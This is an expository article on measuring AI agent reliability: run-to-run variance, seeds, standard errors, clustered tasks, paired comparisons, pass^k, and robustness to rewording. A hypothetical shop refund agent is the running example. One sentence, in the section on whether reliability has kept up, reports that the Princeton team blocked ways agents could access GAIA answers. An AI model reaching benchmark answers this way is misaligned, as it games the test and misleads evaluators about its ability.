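Some tests give nearly the same total every time. The Jais Team ran each of its six models three times on a range of tests, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The test that varied most had only 100 questions, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. On several of the larger tests, including one with more than 14,000 questions, it was 0.2 points or less. Size explains much of this, because lucky and unlucky answers are more likely to cancel out on a larger test. The kind of task probably matters too, since many of these tests ask for one answer to one question, so an early difference has little chance to grow.

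Singh and Vempati ran ten models five times each on a small test of 28 tasks, and the average score typically moved by only about 1.3 points out of 100. Their grader was an ordinary program that always scores the same answer the same way, so all of that movement came from the models. Despite the steady average, 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task passed in some runs and failed in others.

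In *AgentLens*, Podivilov and colleagues ran one coding assistant five times on each of 32 cases (16 scenarios, each with two simulated users). Its overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Yet the assistant passed the automatic checks every time in just 15 cases. It failed every time in one case and had mixed results in the other 16. Half the cases were therefore unstable, although Podivilov and colleagues call them a "small set". The overall score didn't reflect this instability partly because it averages the automatic checks with five other measures, which changed less.

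A steady total makes it easier to tell whether version B of the refund agent is better than version A. But the total doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same requests each time, and the shop has to know that before it can send those requests to its staff instead.

A coarse grader can also make an agent look steadier than it is. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, very different attempts got the same score, so repeated scores that barely moved were evidence only of a stable grader. The shop can check for this by comparing the transcripts of attempts that got the same score.

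### What a repeatable answer is worth

Making the output deterministic helps engineers find faults. If the refund agent refunds 800 dollars for an 80-dollar kettle, an engineer can replay the same attempt, change one instruction and see whether the mistake goes away. Without an exact replay, the mistake might vanish on the second try for reasons unrelated to her change. vLLM lists debugging first among the uses for its batch-invariant mode.

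Making output repeatable doesn't make it right more often, though. SGLang's documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, explains that when the temperature is above zero, the software generates its random draws from a starting number called a *seed*. The same request with the same seed always gets the same answer, but a different seed can produce a different one. Fixing the seed therefore selects one of the many answers the model could have given and repeats it.

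Suppose the agent would handle the kettle request correctly with 90 seeds out of 100. The shop fixes the seed at 42, SGLang's default, which happens to be one of those 90. The agent now passes every time, whether the shop runs the test five times or five hundred, but the repeats add no evidence beyond the first pass. To learn how often the agent succeeds, the shop has to vary the seed. If it chooses five seeds before the test and records them, it gets five different draws, and an engineer can still replay any of them.

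Fixing the seed wouldn't protect the shop's customers either. The next customer might write "my kettle came broken" where the test used "the kettle arrived damaged", which gives the model a different input. If the agent is wrong on 10% of such requests, 10,000 customers who each word theirs differently can expect about 1,000 mistakes in total, with or without a fixed seed. The main difference with a fixed seed is that a customer who sends exactly the same message again will get the same mistake.

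## How many tasks and attempts a score needs

The refund agent handled ordinary requests correctly in 97.8% of its attempts, above the shop's minimum of 97%. Before the shop treats the threshold as met, it needs to know how much the score could vary by chance, both from the choice of the 640 requests and from the five attempts at each.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies standard experimental statistics to language-model tests, treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, apply the same idea to agents that attempt each task several times.

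An agent has some probability ρ of succeeding on a given task. This probability is the same for every attempt, though the outcome can vary. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the score from one attempt has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of ρ(1 − ρ), and the average of N independent attempts has a variance of ρ(1 − ρ)/N.

Now let the task vary as well. Some requests are easier than others, so ρ has a variance of its own across tasks. A task's observed pass rate can differ from the overall average because the task is unusually easy or hard, or because the agent was lucky or unlucky on it. These deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Averaging over M independently drawn tasks then divides the total by M:

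variance of the score = (between-task variance + average within-task variance / N) / M

The square root of this is the *standard error*, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true average.

Adding tasks shrinks both parts, while adding attempts shrinks only the within-task part. With unlimited attempts, the shop would know exactly how the agent does on these 640 requests but nothing about the kinds of request its sample missed.

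### The same thousand attempts, spread differently

Suppose a weaker agent faces 100 requests. It succeeds 90% of the time on half of them and 50% of the time on the other half, so its average is 70%. Each request's success rate is 20 points from that average, so the between-task variance is 0.2², or 0.04. The within-task variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easy requests and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the hard ones, or 0.17 on average. With one attempt per request, the standard error is the square root of (0.04 + 0.17)/100, or 4.6 points.

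If the shop cares only about these 100 requests, the between-task variance does not contribute to the standard error, because there are no other requests to generalize to. The table gives the standard error for both claims, in percentage points.

| Design | Total attempts | All requests of this kind | These requests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 100 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 100 tasks, 10 attempts each | 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
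| 100 tasks, unlimited attempts | unlimited | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 attempt each | 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

For the wider claim, one attempt at each of a thousand tasks gives a much better estimate than ten attempts at each of a hundred. More attempts at the same hundred tasks cannot bring the error below 2.0.

A tester who forgets this and counts the 1,000 attempts at 100 tasks as 1,000 separate tasks will report an error of 1.4 points when the true figure is 2.4. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the same mistake gave an error of 2.5 points instead of 7.3. Similarly, the swings of several points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured by rerunning a whole test came from the same 500 tasks each time, so they don't show how much the score would vary with different tasks.

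To calculate the standard error, Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each task, then dividing the standard deviation of those M averages by the square root of M. This accounts for both the variance between tasks and the variance between attempts at the same task. It overstates the uncertainty if the claim is only about the tasks in the test, as NIST showed with results from 22 models.

NIST also fitted *mixed models*, which estimate the systems' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. These usually give narrower intervals but need more assumptions. They can also separate the variance between questions from the variance between attempts at the same question. The AI systems averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. They were more consistent across attempts at the same table problem, but their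 success varied more from one table problem to the next. Extra attempts would therefore narrow the interval more for the logic score, and extra questions would narrow it more for the table score.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get a steadier score, and the formula shows why. If a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the between-task variance is 1/12 and the average within-task variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question right every time or wrong every time, and the between-task variance alone rises to 1/4. A single run is therefore no more precise, and repeating the questions no longer helps.

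### What the shop's 97.8% supports

A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If the shop repeated the whole study many times, with new requests each time, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true success rate.

The interval around the shop's score depends on how its 70 failures in 3,200 attempts are spread across requests. If 14 requests failed on all five attempts and the rest never failed, all the variance is between requests. The standard error is then 0.58 points, and the interval runs from 96.7% to 98.9%. If every request had the same small chance of failing, the standard error is 0.26 points, and the interval runs from 97.3% to 98.3%. The shop can be fairly confident that it has met its 97% threshold in the second case but not in the first. In the first case, it would need the same score on about 1,250 requests, instead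 of 640, for the whole interval to be above 97%.

The agent's result on the one threshold it missed is also uncertain. It paid 86% of the honest customers who looked suspicious, but the shop required 90%. With only 80 such requests, the interval is 78.4% to 93.6% if the failures are concentrated on as few requests as possible, and 82.6% to 89.4% if they are evenly spread. In the concentrated case, the agent might well have passed on another 80 requests.

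### Small tests and high scores

These intervals assume that scores from repeated studies would follow a normal curve. The central limit theorem makes that nearly true for large tests, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that testers shouldn't rely on it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

If an agent gets 19 of 20 tasks right, the normal-approximation formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 105%, which extends past the maximum possible score. If it gets all 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, as though 20 successes proved the agent perfect. Both faults appeared when Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for a real 20-question test of tool use. They also simulated many tests with known true success rates and found that, at 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true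 rate 92.5% of the time.

That shortfall is modest, but it's an average over systems of every level of ability. It is larger for success rates near 100%, where a shop wants its agent to be. If the true success rate is 97% and the test has 100 independent tasks, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time. Most of the misses occur when the agent happens to fail one task or none, which makes the interval too high and too narrow.

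Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval* or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, given the standard error that rate implies. It can't go above 100%. For 19 successes out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%. In the example with a true rate of 97%, the interval contains that rate about 97% of the time.

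Miller recommends the normal formula, assuming a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues mostly reject it but accept it for tests with thousands of questions, so the disagreement matters most for small tests like the shop's 80 fraudulent requests. The basic Wilson interval assumes one independent result per task. If the shop made several attempts at each task, it would need a Bayesian or mixed model that keeps the attempts grouped by task.

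### Related tasks count for less

The formula divides by M because it assumes the tasks are independent. This assumption often fails because a test includes several questions about one passage or many tasks from one piece of software. If 60 of the shop's 640 requests concern the same recalled kettle, an agent that misunderstands the recall may fail all 60. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*.

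When tasks come in clusters of m, the variance of the score is about 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the tasks were unrelated, where r measures how similar results within a cluster are. Clustering has no effect on the variance when r is 0, but when r is 1, each cluster provides only as much information as a single task. Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster, so they add less information than new tasks do.

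Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems written as variants of shared templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the right score only about half the time. The value of r was about 0.74, so by the formula, the 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 unrelated ones.

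Tasks from the same software project resemble each other much less, but the similarity still reduces the information they provide by some amount. Qiu found that 40 coding tasks from two projects provided about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Miller's remedy is a *clustered standard error*, which is larger than the ordinary standard error when results in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times as large. A report that gave only the number of questions would have made the score look far more precise than it was.

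Clustered errors need a reasonable number of clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that they also fail on small tests. If all the tasks come from one project, the results cannot be used to estimate how much projects differ. Qiu estimates r from earlier tests and widens the new interval to match. For pass@1, this brought the share of intervals containing the right score back to between 93% and 98%, but it did not work for pass@16. A team that has tested earlier versions of its agent already has the data to make this estimate.

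### Comparing two versions

Suppose the shop rewrites the weaker agent's instructions, and version B does 5 points better than version A on each of the 100 requests. With ten attempts per request, A's score has a standard error of about 2.4 points and B's about 2.3. If the shop treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 2.4² + 2.3², or 3.3 points. An observed gain of 5 points then has an interval from −1.6 to 11.6, so the shop can't rule out that B is worse.

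The shop tested both versions on the same requests, however, so it can subtract A's pass rate from B's on each request and analyze the 100 differences. A hard request lowers both pass rates, so its difficulty cancels out in the subtraction. The standard error falls to 1.8 points and the interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5, so the same data now support the conclusion that B is better.

This *paired comparison* requires only keeping the results for each task, and Miller recommends it wherever possible. Real gains are less uniform than in the example, so pairing usually helps less. It also works best with repeated attempts. With one attempt per request, pairing would have reduced the error only from 6.3 to 5.6 points, because most of the uncertainty would have come from luck within each task, which pairing doesn't remove.

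Both versions must also start from the same state. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of a planned experiment found that one system would have received a modified copy of the software and the other the original. The pairing was invalid because tasks with the same name would have started from different software.

With one pass-or-fail result per task, only the tasks where two configurations get different results help show which is better. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, compared configurations of a coding agent on 70 tasks. One solved 44 and another solved 37, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the first solved 10 of the tasks and only the second solved 3, and two equally good configurations would split 13 such tasks at least that unevenly about 9% of the time.

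An average gain can also hide losses. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training, its average pass rate on 104 booking tasks rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, but its observed pass rate fell on 24 of them. They report a standard error of 1.1 points for the 9.3-point gain. Run-to-run variation alone would produce about that much error with 20 attempts per task, so the standard error seems to apply only to these 104 tasks. A standard error for booking tasks in general should also reflect how much the gain varies from task to task.

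### Choosing the size in advance

A *power analysis* works out how large a test must be before anyone runs it. The tester chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and how often the test should detect it. For the usual choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, Miller's formula for paired tests is:

number of tasks = 7.85 × (variance of the true differences + within-task variance of A / N + within-task variance of B / N) / δ²

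The shop wants to detect a gain of 3 points over the weaker agent. It expects the true gain to vary between requests with a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 0.01). It uses the earlier within-task variance of 0.17 for both versions. With one attempt per request, it needs 7.85 × (0.01 + 0.17 + 0.17)/0.03², or about 3,050 requests. With five attempts it needs about 680, and with ten about 380.

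The total number of attempts per version changes much less, from 3,050 to 3,400 to 3,840. In a paired comparison like this one, repeating tasks is nearly as efficient as adding new ones, and it saves the shop from finding and checking more than 2,000 extra requests. Repeats are much less efficient for estimating a single score, because differences in task difficulty don't cancel.

In Miller's example, a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. His stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 he used, and correcting this error would lower the figure to about 730. His advice is still reasonable as a rule of thumb, because the right number depends on variances that the tester has to estimate from earlier results.

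A test with many tasks can still miss a real gain if the gain is concentrated in a few projects. Nguyen simulated his own decision rule on 200 tasks from 20 software projects. The rule had about a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point gain spread evenly across the projects, but only a 25% chance if the gain was confined to four of them. He then applied the rule to three changes that had each led in a first trial on 48 tasks, and none of them met it on new tasks. Two of the gains disappeared. The third was 4.1 points, which fell short of the standard of evidence he had set beforehand but may have been a real improvement that the test was too small to establish.

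### How much repetition matters in a long task

In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts with $80,000 and runs a simulated export business, buying stock, setting prices and answering customers. Pan and colleagues ran each of 15 models ten times. Differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35.2% of the variation in final wealth, and differences between models accounted for the other 64.8%.

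They also estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean that luck played no part in the differences between models' scores. Reliability was 0.63 for a single run, 0.89 for the average of five and 0.94 for the average of ten. These figures are high partly because the models differed so much, with averages from about 21,000 to 188,000 dollars. Models with similar averages are still hard to rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished about 20,000 dollars ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on average, but the standard error of that difference is about 26,000 dollars.

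All 150 runs took place in the same simulated market, so M in the formula is 1. The ten runs per model do not show how the models would do if demand or tariffs were different. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would take several simulated worlds. A tester with money for ten runs who wanted to know which model trades better in general would learn more from one run in each of ten markets than from ten runs in one.

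### When repeats cost too much

Three runs cost roughly three times as much as one, and a single attempt at a long task can take hours. A small team may reasonably object that it can afford only one run or none.

Pairing is the cheapest option because it uses results the team already has. The next is to spend money on new tasks before repeats, as long as new tasks are cheap. The shop has thousands of old requests, so it could have tested 3,200 of them once each. The standard error would then have been about 0.26 points however the failures were distributed, and a score of 97.8% would have cleared the threshold. But the shop would not have learned which requests fail every time.

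New tasks can be expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a contract-reading test whose 510 labelled documents cost an estimated $2 million. For a single score, the most efficient number of attempts per task is the square root of [(cost of a task / cost of an attempt) × (within-task variance / between-task variance)]. If preparing a request costs as much as ten attempts, the weaker agent's figures give the square root of (10 × 0.17/0.04), or between six and seven attempts per request. If preparation costs no more than one attempt, the most efficient number is two.

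A team can also repeat only the tasks with unstable results. Nguyen ran an unchanged coding agent eight times on 128 tasks. It failed 83 of them every time and solved 10 every time, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35. If he had known in advance which ones they were, he could have run every task once and only those 35 seven more times, for a total of 373 attempts instead of 1,024. The agent may still be able to solve some of the 83, since an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

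The choice of which tasks to repeat can also distort the score. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on a request 90% of the time, and the shop makes two attempts, adding eight more only if they disagree. Two successes then count as 100%, and the estimate for such requests averages 95.8%. To avoid this, the shop can use an earlier run to find the unstable requests and set in advance the number of attempts for each request. It can then compute the final score from new attempts only, giving every request equal weight.

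## Whether the system succeeds every time and when details change

Suppose the refund agent gets the kettle request right in five of six attempts. Its 83% success rate is the right figure for a customer who will send the request once. A shop that gets the same request every day also wants to know the agent's chance of going a whole week without a mistake, which is much lower.

Two measures describe performance over repeated attempts. Averaged over the tasks, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service test. Increasing k can never lower pass@k or raise pass^k.

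### Estimating both from the same attempts

A tester who has seen c successes in n attempts might estimate pass^k by raising c/n to the power k. For five successes in six attempts and k = 4, this gives (5/6)^4, or 48%. Such estimates are too high on average, because lucky sets of attempts raise the fourth power more than unlucky ones lower it. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, its chance of four successes in a row is 41%, but estimates made this way from six attempts average 51%.

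Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, use estimators that avoid this error. The idea is to look at every group of k attempts that the tester could pick out of the n, and count the groups that meet the condition:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Six attempts contain 15 possible groups of four. If five attempts succeed, only 5 of those groups leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. All 15 groups contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. The tester calculates both estimates for each task, then averages each one across tasks.

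The method is right on average because the chance that any group of k independent attempts all succeed is the probability the tester wants to estimate. It needs at least k attempts per task, though, and its estimate for any one task is coarse. With six attempts, the estimate of pass^4 can only be 0, 1/15, 5/15 or 1.

### Two agents with the same score

Two refund agents could both have a pass@1 of 80%. One is erratic and has an 80% chance of succeeding on each request, while the other is steady and always succeeds on 80% of requests and always fails on the rest.

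| k | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k | Steady agent, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 41% | 80% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 17% | 80% |

For a given pass@1, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same success rate and highest when each task either always succeeds or always fails. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes.

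The shop's own agent got 3,130 of its 3,200 attempts at ordinary requests right. If the 70 failures fell on 70 different requests, then 570 of the 640 requests succeeded all five times, and pass^5 is 89.1%. If instead 14 requests failed all five times, pass^5 is 97.8%. The agent beat the shop's 97% threshold either way, because the shop had set it for single attempts.

pass^k is a stricter score, but whether it is a better one depends on how the agent will be used. If 10,000 customers each send one request, and their requests resemble the ones in the test, the erratic agent and the steady agent will both make about 2,000 mistakes. pass^k matters when the same request recurs, or when the shop is deciding whether to send difficult requests to its staff, because doing so would help only with the steady agent.

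### Easy questions, sixteen times

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested whether leading models get easy questions right every time. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Their exam has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. The correct answer may also change. Eighteen models answered all 544 questions six times each, for a total of 58,752 attempts.

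A family's score is the product of the pass^4 estimates for its four questions. It estimates the chance that a model would succeed in all of sixteen attempts, four at each question. If a model makes six attempts at each question and fails only one of the 24, the estimate for that question falls to 1/3 and the family scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%, instead of 100%.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All sixteen in a family |
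|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

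The top five models averaged 85.8% when all sixteen attempts had to succeed. Small differences on a single attempt became large under this requirement. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind on all sixteen.

Much of that widening is arithmetic, but it also matters whether a system keeps failing the same questions or fails unpredictably across many. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 97.8% chance of success on every attempt at every question, it would get all sixteen attempts right on only 70% of questions. It actually did so on 92.4%, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. It failed 2.2% of single attempts, and allowing it four attempts per question reduced the failure rate only to 2.1%, so it closely resembles the steady agent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is more erratic, since its score rises 15 points when one success in four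 is enough and falls 16 when all four must succeed.

Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the sixteen-attempt measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since the top models got at least one attempt right in nearly every family. This is a generous test of ability, because a model passes by answering any one of a family's four questions correctly once in sixteen attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra passed on every family but still almost always failed about ten questions.

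A model's success can depend heavily on which detail changes. For each of the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed at all, it failed only one question and got the other three right every time. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, models failed one variant in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three questions in only 11 of 324 attempts combined. Reviewers had checked that the variant was clear and that its logic matched the others. A tester who wrote only the other three questions would have seen few failures.

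More reasoning before answering helped some models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on all sixteen at its low setting and 67.6% at its highest, while its chance of at least one success per family stayed near 99%, so the extra reasoning mostly made it more consistent. But Gemini 4 Neon did no better at its highest setting than at its low one, and Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42 points on mathematical tasks but only 3 on reading pictures. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, so a shop whose agent reads photographed receipts can't count on more reasoning to prevent such mistakes.

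### How far those results reach

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel had got it wrong at least once. This makes the set harder for models than its simplicity suggests, so the exam's percentages don't estimate how often a model fails on everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the panel's weaknesses shouldn't have counted directly against most of them, though they may share those weaknesses. The selection affects the comparison between one attempt and sixteen less than it affects the absolute scores, but the size of that gap still depends on which questions are in the set.

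The models also had no tools. In many products, a model that miscounts the letters in a word could run a line of code, and might then get the answer right. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded every answer. A model from Anthropic reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly correct, but that review could not catch wrong answers that the grader had passed.

Four people tried each original question once, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that stayed in the exam. That is below the best models' scores, and it slightly overstates human accuracy because Kelly and colleagues had dropped questions that more than one of the four got wrong. Nobody asked the same people the same questions four times or gave them the variants, so there is no human score to compare with the 92.4%. It would be unwise to assume that such a score would be close to 100%.

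### Separating steadiness from skill

A higher pass^k can mean that an agent has become more skilled, more consistent or both. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure consistency separately from skill, along with three other properties that engineers look for in aircraft and nuclear plants. *Consistency* is whether repeated attempts turn out the same way. *Robustness* is whether the agent copes when conditions change, and *predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results. They define *safety* as how often the agent breaks its rules and how bad the consequences are.

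The study tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that require browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times.

For a task with an observed success rate of p, the consistency of its outcome is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times, because both are perfectly consistent. Four successes out of five give (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and an even split would give 0.

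This formula corrects an error in the preprint, which divided one kind of variance by another that didn't match it, according to the team's results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. With four successes in five, the old calculation gave 1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25, which the software then changed to zero. Every task with mixed results scored zero in this way, so an agent with one failure in five scored no better than an agent with two. Four readers had independently noticed the mistake.

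In the updated results, average outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of its tasks but had a consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents, mainly because it failed consistently. Consistency is therefore valuable only when the success rate is also good.

The corrected formula still makes agents look somewhat steadier than they are. If an agent's true chance on a task is 50%, its true consistency is 0, but five attempts can't split evenly, and its consistency score would average 0.20. Princeton replies that the formula only describes the observed attempts and isn't meant to estimate what more attempts would show. That is reasonable as long as nobody compares scores from five attempts with scores from fifty.

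Predictability was more of a problem. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every request is perfectly *calibrated*, but the shop can't use its confidence to decide which refunds to check. For that, the agent needs *discrimination*, meaning that it reports higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. Guessing would give a discrimination score of 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate one, which succeeded on 80% of tasks, scored only 0.54.

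The safety score was 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a rule violation and the average severity of those violations. The overall reliability score excluded it so that good behaviour in most cases could not hide a rare disaster. A model judged the violations, which is itself a source of error.

### Rewording requests and breaking tools

The agent should do the same thing whether a customer writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". To test this, Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five rewordings of each task. In separate tests, they made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed the names and formats of the data the tools returned. Each robustness score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. If the refund agent gets 90% of requests right as originally worded and 72% when reworded, it scores 0.80.

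Most agents still performed well when tools broke, scoring between 0.81 and 1.00, with eight of the 15 scoring 1.00. Rewording hurt performance more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find this surprising, since a broken tool seems a bigger problem than different wording.

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested agents on software repair, data transformation and tool calling, and found that agents which handled rewording well were still brittle when the structure of the task changed. The two teams' results probably differ because they changed different things. Rabanser and colleagues reordered fields and altered date formats, and they acknowledge that this covers only part of what agents meet in practice. Raj and colleagues renamed functions throughout a program and, in another test,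 moved the problem description into a separate issue tracker that the agent had to search. A shop about to replace its order system would learn more from the second kind of test.

The two teams also measured different things. A ratio of success rates can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the refund agent handles only requests 1 to 50 correctly in the original words and only requests 51 to 100 correctly in the new ones. Its success rate is 50% both times, so its robustness score is a perfect 1, even though every result changed. Raj and colleagues compare the agent's outputs and its sequences of actions pair by pair, which would reveal these changes. They also test whether the agent is perfectly consistent, but it is more useful to know how much the agent varies, since one mismatch is enough to show that it isn't perfectly consistent.

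The shop could word each request five different ways instead of repeating the same wording five times. This takes the same number of attempts and is closer to what customers do, but a failure could then be due to either the wording or luck. The shop could begin to tell these apart by trying two wordings three times each. Three successes with one wording and three failures with the other would be strong evidence that the wording made the difference.

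Somebody also has to check that the new wording asks for the same thing, because unchecked rewordings can make a good agent look fragile. "My kettle arrived broken, please sort it out" could be a request for a replacement. Of the 251 families that passed the human test in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues threw out 115 after a closer look found ambiguous questions, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task.

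### Whether reliability has kept up

Rabanser and colleagues had found that accuracy was improving more than reliability. For the final version of their paper, the Princeton team blocked several ways agents could access the GAIA answers, then added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The gap remained. The newer models were noticeably more accurate but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

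Part of that gap comes from how the reliability score works. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and an agent can do well on two of those while failing most of its tasks. The agent that completed 16.7% of tasks has an overall reliability of 0.69, and the best agent has 0.87, so accuracy had far more room to rise. The flat results on GAIA are harder to attribute to the scoring, because the newer models had room to improve there.

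Newer models did much better on the simple questions of *Humanity's First Exam*. Claude Fable 5.1 got all sixteen attempts right in 49.7% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 73.7%. The failure rate on single attempts also fell, from 14.3% to 6.6%, so accuracy and consistency improved together. This is consistent with the Princeton results. Once pass@1 is high enough, pass^k has to rise, because it can't fall below 1 − k(1 − pass@1), whereas Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that greater accuracy wouldn't automatically improve them.

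The important disagreement is over whether accuracy will make the other measures unnecessary. An agent that is right 99.99% of the time may be useful even if nobody can predict its remaining mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, list this among the reasons they could be wrong. They answer that high-stakes work without supervision needs a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach it. For a shop with 10,000 requests a month, that range means between ten mistakes a month and about one a year.

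They also acknowledge that reliability might still be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their data can't yet test this guess about engineering, because no agent in the study is close to 99%.

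### What a 27-hour time horizon leaves out

METR describes a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people first do the tasks to establish how long each one takes a human. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives its chance of success at each task length. The model's *50% time horizon* is the length at which that chance is 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

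A 50% success rate is useful for tracking progress but not for deciding which tasks to delegate. One simple way to estimate how long a task the same model could complete 99% of the time is to assume that it has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. Setting this to 0.99 gives t = 0.0145h. For a horizon of 27 hours, that is between 23 and 24 minutes.

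METR's figures for 80% success can be used to test the assumption of a constant failure rate. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. The assumption predicts an 80% horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes, more than four times METR's estimate. For GPT-4, which had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes, it predicts 77 seconds, while METR estimated 37. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, so the exact numbers may have changed, but the assumption looks much too optimistic.

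The reason is probably that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. So on these tasks GPT-5 was much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. A model fails some short tasks every time, which lowers its 80% horizon.

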